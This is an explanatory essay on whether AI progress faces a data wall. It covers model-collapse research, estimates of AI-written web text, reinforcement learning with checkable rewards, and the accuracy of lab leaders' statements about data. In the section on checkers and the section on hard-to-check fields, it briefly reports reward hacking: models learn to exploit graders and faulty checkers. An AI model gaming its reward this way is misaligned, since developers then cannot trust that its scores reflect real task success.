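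These results are encouraging but leave one large doubt. TinyStories has few of the rare facts and unusual styles that people worry about losing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" stories in the vocabulary of a small child. In a separate test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Later theory supports the result only for some kinds of model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely even when every old example stays in the data.

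### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a much gloomier conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. They also studied linear regression, but in their version the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and more examples from the same source repeat the same mistake. With $n$ examples in total, of which a share $p$ is synthetic, the error is approximately

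$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $c^2$ measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. More data shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged.

The claim about 1% is correct, but the damage can be tiny. With $p = 0.01$, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of $c^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. At a 10% share, the two errors are equal at just 100 examples per input, and at 50% the remaining error is a quarter of $c^2$. The share and quality of the synthetic text matter far more than whether there is any.

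Their definition of "synthetic" is also broad enough to cover any training data that differs in distribution from the test data, which would include human text on other subjects or from another decade. Developers routinely use such text because it teaches models things that text resembling the test data doesn't cover, and the formula has no term for that benefit.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on mixtures of machine-written children's stories and another small model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from more data. Based on their theory, the researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually. When they trained only on imitations, deeper models did better up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion. That is a concern for developers whose models and synthetic datasets both keep growing, although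 nobody would train a frontier model on imitations alone.

### What counts as collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define it as an increase in average loss, whether any increase, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Another defines it as a change in the scaling law. The rest concern what the model can produce, such as vanishing variance, merged or missing categories, lost rare cases and output that real data would never contain.

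The 1.64-fold error in the regression result is a collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. The same disagreement arose over an image-generation experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

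Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic rise in average loss is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add more and filter it better. They expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how quickly. Their reading of the experiments is sensible but not independent, since Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper.

They also estimated how many rounds of training it would take for a model that only copied frequencies to collapse completely. The number is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy (a measure of variety), so with a web-sized dataset developers could train trillions of models before that happened. Rare facts would disappear far sooner, so the estimate is reassuring only about complete collapse.

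### When a company makes its own text

A company that generates its own training text knows which documents a model wrote. It can keep all its human text, base the new text on real pages, and test a mixture on small models before an expensive run. This approach is much closer to accumulation than to the Nature experiment, and it usually involves far fewer than nine generations.

It is still unclear how much human text the company needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of human data don't stop collapse but sufficiently large amounts do, and tries to work out a bound. Roberts and colleagues still found a benefit when rewrites made up 71% of the training data, but over only one generation.

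The risk of collapse may also depend on whether each model is trained from scratch or starts from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no frontier model had started from its predecessor's parameters. *SIGMA* (2026) tests both options and treats inherited parameters as the realistic case. A model that inherits parameters can pick up errors from them as well as from its training data, so a company that retrains an old model on that model's output should test for collapse more carefully.

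Filtering can reduce the harm or make it worse. Suppose that in the bell-curve example, a quality filter keeps the half of the numbers closest to the mean because typical numbers are thought to be safest. The variance falls to 14% of its previous value in a single round, a larger drop than expected from 100 rounds without a filter. A filter that selects text resembling an average textbook could reduce the variety of language in the same way.

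Checks against something outside the model, such as running code, are safer, but they don't restore the kinds of output the model has stopped producing. If a model always solves a problem in the same correct way, every copy of that solution passes. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. In that experiment, the synthetic share of the data was the main predictor of collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had rigorously studied how well filtering prevents collapse, and there is still little evidence.

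### When the web fills with unlabelled machine text

A developer that crawls the web doesn't know which pages a model wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with a detector called Open Pangram and the English pages with a second one as well. They then used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to correct for human-written pages that a detector flags and machine-written pages that it misses.

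They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites with the most important incoming links, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses.

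Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Open Pangram flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Both studies drew on Common Crawl, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so the choice of language makes the gap harder to explain. If 24% of Pew's pages were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it must have caught fewer than 40% of the machine-written ones:

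$$\frac{0.10 - 0.01\times0.76}{0.24}\approx 0.39$$

The most likely reasons for the gap are that Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and did not adjust for pages the detector missed. The 24% figure probably includes many pages that people wrote and a model edited. Training on these may do less harm than training on pages a model wrote alone.

False positives are fairly rare. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center, so around a tenth of the pages it flagged in July 2026 may be mistakes. Graphite, a company that has published several studies of AI-written articles, tested three other detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8%. Its earlier work used a detector with a rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). False positives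 matter most where AI text is scarce. In January 2026, Open Pangram flagged 0.76% of Pew's .gov pages, or only five pages.

The larger uncertainty is how many machine-written pages go undetected. Visokay and colleagues used their second detector only on English text, partly because it caught just 15% of machine-written text in other languages.

The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. An earlier study put the share at 35% for newly published websites by mid-2025, according to Western Standard's *AI now writes a third of the internet's new content*. Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite found the share among new English articles roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the share among new pages is stable, the share across the whole web can keep rising as new pages replace old ones.

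This barely changes the date at which human text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by at most 10% a year. If models wrote a third of the additions, the growth in human text would fall to about 7%. Text from before 2022 is also safe, since large developers have their own copies and Common Crawl's archive is free. Even a fresh crawl, as Pew points out, includes many pages too old for a model to have written, so using one doesn't amount to replacing human text.

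The harm is more likely to show up in what models know about recent events, products and research, which old crawls can't cover. Developers can run detectors on new pages and can tolerate wrongly discarding 1% of the human-written ones. If 24% of pages are machine-written, a detector that catches 80% of them would lower the share to about 6%, while one that catches 15% would lower it only to about 21%. Developers can also favour well-connected sites, but would then lose the local and specialist material that only small sites publish.

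People choose what to publish and often correct it first, so unlabelled text isn't necessarily harmful. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks of models that learn from one another, links collapse to contamination from unstable sources rather than to synthetic data itself. But a developer that doesn't know where a page came from can't tell whether anyone checked it.

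### Signs of harm

Lost variety is the easiest sign of harm to check for. Each document can look fine alone, so reviewers need to read many together. A developer can also compare machine-written and human text on the same subjects, counting repeated openings and phrases and measuring how much the documents differ in meaning. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites earlier work in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied over successive generations. Pew found that contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose on the web from 0.87 to 2.36 per 10,000 words between January 2023 and January 2026.

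Weaker performance on rare cases is harder to see because it barely changes the average loss. If rare material makes up 1% of a test set and the loss on it rises by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005. A small improvement on common text would cancel that out. Developers should report results separately for uncommon facts, smaller languages and unusual styles, and compare them with those of a model trained on the same human text but no synthetic text.

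A third warning sign is a model that improves on benchmarks but not on held-out human text. Changing the format of the benchmark questions helps show whether the model learned the subject or only practised the test. The held-out text should date from before November 2022 or come from writers the developer has commissioned. Up to a quarter of a random sample of today's web could be machine-written, and a model that has learned to imitate other models would score well on that part.

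## Counting reinforcement learning and commissioned data

The 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues counted are pretraining text. Reinforcement learning instead needs tasks that a model can attempt and a way to score the attempts. A few million tokens of tasks can produce billions of tokens of attempts, so a developer short of web text may still have plenty of training data.

### How a checked attempt becomes training data

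With verifiable rewards, a program computes the score. For a maths problem it compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. In the version that DeepSeek uses, each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage":

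$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model attempts a problem 8 times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx+1.7$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43\approx-0.6$. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even tokens in a mistake that the model later corrected. Training still works because, over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts.

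If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of wasting a group of $G$ attempts in this way is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts, that is 85% for a task the model solves 1% of the time, 19% at a 10% success rate and practically zero at 50%. The formula is symmetric, so a task the model solves 99% of the time is just as wasteful as one it solves 1% of the time.

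The scarce input is therefore tasks of suitable difficulty with reliable checkers. A task such as a maths problem also stops being useful once the model always solves it, whereas a good web page can help train every new generation of models.

Checkers also take work to build. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests. A model wrote programs to generate tests, and the researchers kept the tests that gave the right results on correct submissions and revealed flaws in incorrect ones. If a checker accepts bad answers, training reinforces whatever got them accepted, which researchers call reward hacking.

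### From DeepSeek-R1 to the runs of 2026

The best-documented early case in open work is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The run had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts. It needed very little human text. DeepSeek's 26,000 maths questions average 122 tokens each, about 3.2 million tokens in all, while pretraining had used 14.8 trillion. (The published numbers don't quite fit together. DeepSeek reports 1.6 passes over the questions, which implies about 208,000 of them, but lists only around 80,000 reasoning tasks.)

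R1-Zero did depend on what it had learned in pretraining. The pretraining text included a lot of maths and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek researchers think this text helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text. Microsoft used no synthetic text at that stage and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. Reinforcement learning then began without examples of model reasoning, and the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. The result is good evidence that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without copying a stronger one, although Microsoft markets the model partly on its clean data and no filter catches every machine-written page.

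The training runs have also grown. The table compares R1-Zero with the larger of the two models that the Chinese company Xiaomi describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

| | R1-Zero | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per step | 32 | 1,568 |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 16 |
| Attempts per step | 512 | 25,088 |
| Tokens per attempt | Up to 32,768, later 65,536 | About 110,000 to 150,000 on average |

Each attempt by Xiaomi's model is about as long as a book, and one reinforcement learning step uses around 3 billion tokens. About 9,400 steps would process as many tokens as the model's pretraining, which used 30 trillion. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage, during which the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering in 2025 because checking each attempt took too long.

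Two studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning can't simply replace pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between the two. When the budget was small, starting reinforcement learning early wasted compute because the model was still too weak. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its calculations the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. These results come from a tiny model and a theoretical one, so they can't show how a frontier company should divide its budget. But if reinforcement learning works better on a well-pretrained model, a shortage of text could eventually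 limit reinforcement learning too.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

How serious that would be depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

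Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two test problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

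Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' gains. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school maths questions, and found correct reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did let models solve new problems.

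*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* supports the same conclusion. Success on one attempt kept rising with more reinforcement learning, but success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model.

These results may partly reflect how little training the tested models had received. One coding model that Yue and colleagues examined had trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many steps as R1-Zero. They suggest that larger runs and tasks with many rounds of interaction might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to these results, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the tasks come in a suitable order.

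This could work because a higher success rate means fewer wasted groups. By the formula above, a model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts learns nothing from 98% of its groups of 16 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 10%, it learns something from 81% of them. Training in stages could therefore lead to solutions that the original model would almost never find. How often that happens in practice is still disputed.

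In long tasks, reliability is also harder to distinguish from ability. If a task has 50 steps, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes without an error 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A customer who wants a working program would reasonably call that improvement a new ability.

The difference still matters for the data wall. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, its gains should fade once the model usually solves in one attempt problems that used to take it hundreds. Further progress would then require a better pretrained model, which means more text or better use of it.

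### How little each attempt reveals

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information the two provide. In pretraining, the model is shown the correct next token each time, which Ord estimates provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 25% success rate, it provides 0.8 bits.

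A model may have to generate 10,000 tokens to get that bit, or a million on the longest tasks. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of training. By his measure, the passes and fails in one of Xiaomi's training steps provide at most 25,088 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, from about 3 billion tokens.

R1-Zero shows why this measure can mislead. Its 5.3 million attempts gave at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from about 1.8 million tokens, or 13 books. Yet reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, which pretraining on 13 more books could not do. Either those bits were unusually valuable, or it takes little information to steer a model toward solutions it can already find. The second explanation fits the results of Yue and colleagues well.

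Ord accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. Grading takes 12.7% of Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning budget, and it includes comparing solutions that all pass the tests.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time. In *How well does RL scale*, he extends this to a rough estimate that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

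He attributes the fast early progress to a low starting point. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only about doubles the total, to 200 units. The next hundredfold increase raises it to 10,100.

This part of the argument is plausible, but his estimates of the returns rest on a few models from one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that evidence on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The information argument can't establish the returns either. Even if reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every level, each further tenfold increase could still help as much as it does in pretraining.

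Ord guesses that the shortage of information will make progress narrower, so that models become deeply skilled at the tasks developers train them on but show fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. DeepSeek's results offer some support. In one stage of training, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. When a later stage added training on human preferences, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score barely changed. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expects skills to transfer more widely. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview, he says that work on maths improves a model's legal reasoning, but he gives no measurements.

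### Buying tasks instead of text

If the gains are narrow, developers will need tasks from every field they care about, and many of those tasks don't exist on the web. In his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue argues that a lack of data will limit how quickly AI can automate the economy. He thinks developers are running short of both public text and hard tasks for reinforcement learning.

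Depue estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and he expects over $100 billion a year by 2030. He gives no source for the first figure, and the forecast requires spending to nearly double every year. Both figures are useful as informed guesses.

If commissioned writing cost ten cents a word, $7 billion would buy 70 billion words, or about 88 billion tokens. That is 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on, and even $100 billion would buy only about 4%. If an expert-written task with a checker cost $1,000, $7 billion would buy 7 million tasks, nearly 90 times as many as the reasoning tasks DeepSeek listed for R1. Both prices are assumptions chosen to show the scale. Commissioned writing therefore can't replace the web in pretraining, but commissioned tasks could greatly expand reinforcement learning.

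A simulated work environment can provide more training than a single question. It might be a copy of a company's accounting software with invented invoices, where the model has to find an overpayment and a program checks the ledger afterwards. Changing the invoices creates a new task with little extra work. Xiaomi trained on environments for coding, office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity, and varied the software the model acted through so that it wouldn't learn to rely on the quirks of one program.

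Developers can also have models write the tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates tasks at scale for agents (models that use tools to complete a job). *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks. These methods ease the shortage most where the checker is easy to build. For example, when a program inserts a bug into working code, the original code shows what a correct repair looks like. It is harder for a model to write a reliable answer key for a legal question that it can't answer itself.

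User conversations are another source. DeepSeek took some prompts for its helpfulness training from users who had agreed to share their data. These conversations show what people ask for, but users often accept answers without checking them. The most valuable work data belongs to businesses, and a commenter on Depue's essay argued that most large companies will insist that AI developers keep none of it.

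Depue expects exclusive data to become a major advantage for its owners. McGrew thinks its value will fall, because much of it comes from work such as calling customers or running surveys, which AI systems will be able to repeat cheaply. He is probably right about surveys, but an AI system can't reproduce twenty years of patient records without waiting twenty years for the outcomes.

### Fields where answers are hard to check

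Depue says that today's models would "surely" be as good at accounting, many medical tasks and legal advice as at programming if developers had as much data for them. That assumes the amount of data is the main difference. Programming also has tests that run in seconds. Accounting has some equivalents, such as checking whether a ledger balances, but a flaw in a contract may only be discovered in a lawsuit years later, and experts often disagree about what good advice would have been.

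When no program can check the answer, developers usually have another model grade it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that models learn to exploit such graders as training goes on. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It also left mathematical proofs out of its training tasks because their correctness is hard to determine.

The boundary can move quickly, though. In December 2025, less than a year later, DeepSeek reported that a version of V3.2 had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Xiaomi had a model compare finished solutions and reports gains in web development, where tests can't measure whether a page looks good. Any list of fields that reinforcement learning can't reach should therefore include a date. But proofs may be an unusually easy case, because each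 step either follows or doesn't, unlike in a diagnosis or a business plan.

### Has progress stopped?

The claim that a lack of data would halt AI progress can now be compared with almost two years of results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, the month of Sutskever's "peak data" talk, scores about 142.7. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, scores 167, a gain of 24 points in 21 months, or about 14 points a year.

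So anyone who expected progress to stop soon after "peak data" was wrong. The record is much weaker evidence on the other two claims in the data-wall debate, that developers have nearly used up public text and that gains from pretraining are slowing. The index measures finished systems, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much text or reinforcement learning went into either model. The whole gain could have come from more reinforcement learning on a similar pretrained model, or much of it could have come from better pretraining.

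The gain may not divide cleanly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose a new pretrained model with the old reinforcement learning would have gained 6 points, and the old pretrained model with new reinforcement learning would have gained 8. If the two together gained 24, the remaining 10 points came from the combination. This is plausible because a better pretrained model solves more hard tasks at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning needs those occasional successes. To measure each part, a developer would have to give its old and new pretrained models the same reinforcement learning and publish the results. Xiaomi's 14-point gain on DeepSWE is easier to interpret because the score rose during a single reinforcement-learning run.

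Some of the rise in the index may also come from models reasoning longer before they answer, which improves scores without new training data. Benchmarks mostly use tasks with checkable answers, which are best suited to reinforcement learning, so an index built from them could rise quickly while progress in law or medicine was much slower.

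## Recording what lab leaders said and what followed

Outsiders can't tell from benchmark scores how much text a company has left or how much its last pretraining run improved its models, so they mostly depend on what lab leaders tell them. A statement is far easier to judge later if someone wrote down the exact claim before anyone knew the outcome.

### What to write down

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether the company had run out of data. A useful record of the answer would look like this:

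| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "the data situation is still quite good. There's still lots to go." |
| Date | March 2023 |
| Post and access | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, able to see what it had trained on |
| Audience | Public podcast, recorded at OpenAI's offices |
| Claim it concerns | Whether developers have nearly used up public text (he denied it) |
| What would prove it wrong | The largest training datasets stop growing within two years |
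| Outcome | They kept growing |

Sutskever added that data would run out at some point. That prediction belongs in a separate entry, because he gave no date and nothing could prove it wrong. Quoting only half of his answer can make him sound like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which half.

Speakers rarely say what would prove them wrong, so whoever records a claim has to choose a test, preferably straight away. The two-year limit in the table is easy to pick now that the result is known. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had built GPT-4.5 by scaling up compute and data. That is better evidence than Llama 3, because Sutskever was talking about his own company.

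A speaker's reputation can outlast their access to inside information. Sutskever had been away from OpenAI for a year and a half when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that companies now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He cited what people say on Twitter for both points, so neither should count as inside information.

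Lab leaders can give less detail on a podcast because competitors listen too. In 2023, Patel also asked where there was text nobody had collected yet, and Sutskever replied that he obviously couldn't answer for OpenAI.

Companies edit what they publish, so anyone who wants to quote a company's document later should save a copy rather than rely on a link. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted a line from its GPT-4.5 paper within hours of releasing it.

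### Garbled quotations

Quotations change as people copy them, sometimes harmlessly. In the transcription on CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, Sutskever tells the 2024 NeurIPS conference that "we've hit peak data". Other versions use "achieved" instead of "hit", which means the same thing.

A copy headed *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever predicts the end of AI pre-training* has "peak information" instead. It also has "AI mannequin" for "AI model" and "this 12 months" for "this year", so software probably replaced words with synonyms to disguise a copied article. Few readers would trust that page, but it can still appear in a search for the quotation.

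Errors that read fluently are more dangerous. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the South Korean business newspaper 아시아경제, quotes Sutskever as saying in a keynote that we have nearly mined out the gold mine of the internet. This is probably a garbled version of the NeurIPS talk, in which he compared data to fossil fuel. The new image changes the claim, because a mined-out gold mine is nearly empty, while oil production can peak with a great deal of oil still in the ground.

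Sometimes a summary reports a statement roughly correctly but attributes it to the wrong person. In a December 2025 interview, Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini, described a shift from plentiful data to a data-limited regime. An English summary by yfgit2012 (2026) credits the interview to Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, so a reader who trusted the summary would record a Google statement as evidence about OpenAI. One clue to the error is that the summary has "Bubeck" explaining how DeepMind evaluates its models.

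Official transcripts also have errors. In Patel's transcript of the 2023 interview, Sutskever says that "most of the default enforcement learning is coming from AIs", but he almost certainly said "data for reinforcement learning". On the page for the 2025 interview, Patel writes that he wants transcripts "reworded to read like essays". Reworded transcripts are pleasant to read and accurate enough for the meaning, but anyone who needs exact words has to check the recording. The same is true of The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a copyedited conversation among Google's Gemini leaders.

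The meaning of a remark can depend on the question that prompted it. In an April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was no longer "compute constrained" on the best models it could produce. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* took this to mean that OpenAI was no longer struggling to get enough computing power. According to the machine-generated notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the group was discussing how far ordinary pretraining could go, and the point was that data had replaced compute as the limit. Both readings could be true, but only the second bears on whether data will limit scaling.

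Paraphrases can also change a claim. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "our last non-chain-of-thought model", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Fortune reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built with the same pretraining method as its earlier ones. That is a much bigger claim, because a developer can pretrain a model in the old way and then teach it to reason, as DeepSeek did with R1.

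Critics of the labs make the same kind of mistake. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman as claiming that "we now know how to build AGI" as people usually understand it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In the blog post from January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Dropping "confident" turns a strong belief into a statement of fact and makes any later doubt look like a bigger retreat.

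### What they said about data

The table gives ten statements about data and scaling, in the order in which people made them. The results are as of October 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Statement in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | Plenty of data is left for now | Right |
| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | All data will soon be synthetic | Wrong so far |
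| November 2024 | Altman | "there is no wall" | Depends on what he meant |
| December 2024 | Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence | Data has peaked, and pretraining as we know it will end | Roughly right on supply; no date for the end |
| January 2025 | Elon Musk, chief executive of xAI | AI companies have used up human data | Wrong for the field, unknown for xAI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team | Data now limits some of the work more than compute does | Plausible, but outsiders can't check it |
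| November 2025 | Vinyals, co-lead of Gemini | Gemini 3 gained as much from pretraining as any earlier version | Google published no figures |
| November 2025 | Sutskever | A hundred times the scale would not transform AI | Open |
| December 2025 | Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | Doubts that data is running out | Plausible if video counts |
| December 2025 | Borgeaud, pretraining lead for Gemini | The field is entering a data-limited regime | Fits the public evidence |

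**Sutskever's** three statements are consistent with a large, fixed stock of data that developers are steadily using up, although the first two can look like a change of mind. In March 2023 he called the data situation "still quite good", and 21 months later, in his NeurIPS talk, he spoke of "peak data". In November 2025 he told Patel that pretraining "will run out of data" at some point. Since he still put this in the future almost a year after the talk, by "peak data" he probably meant that the stock of text had stopped growing, not that companies had already used it all. Villalobos and colleagues had found much the same, with the stock growing by at most 10% a year.

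He seems to have become less optimistic about scaling. In 2023 he expected the approach to go "really, really far", though he already doubted that the approach in exactly that form would lead to AGI. In 2025 he said the "age of scaling" ran from roughly 2020 to 2025 and predicted a return to an "age of research". He agreed that a model trained at a hundred times the scale would be different, but did not think it would transform everything.

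That forecast needs a clearer test. According to Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, a page of excerpts from the April 2025 video, OpenAI raises the GPT number by one for each hundredfold increase. Sutskever was therefore talking about a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which many people considered transformative. One could measure how much a hundredfold increase in pretraining raises Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and compare that with the earlier step. But no company has published a comparison that holds everything else fixed, and people could still disagree about whether the result counts as "transformed".

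**Altman and Musk.** Altman posted "there is no wall" on X in November 2024, while reporters were writing about disappointing training runs. It is the hardest statement in the table to score because he didn't specify what kind of wall he meant. If he meant that AI systems would keep improving, he was right, as the rise in Epoch AI's index since then shows. If he meant that OpenAI had enough data, its GPT-4.5 team gave a different impression five months later. If he meant that pretraining would keep improving models at the old rate, the answer depends on results that OpenAI hasn't released. The post is too vague to score confidently, and its supporters and critics may be judging different claims.

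His remark on synthetic data was easier to test. At an event in London in May 2023, he said he was confident that all data would soon be synthetic. More than three years later, developers use a lot of synthetic text, but it made up less than a quarter of the training tokens for Upstage's Solar Open, and Microsoft used none to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. "Soon" is vague, but three years is a long time in this field, and neither model came close to using only synthetic data.

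Musk made the most extreme claim, saying in January 2025 that AI companies had basically exhausted the sum of human knowledge for training the year before. If that had been true across the field, datasets of human text should have stopped growing, but DeepSeek's training data more than doubled between R1 and V4. Some of that increase could be repeated or synthetic text, but Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human text. Both companies used far less than Villalobos and colleagues estimated was available. Musk may have been right about the text xAI had collected, which he was in a good position to know, but he was talking about the whole industry.

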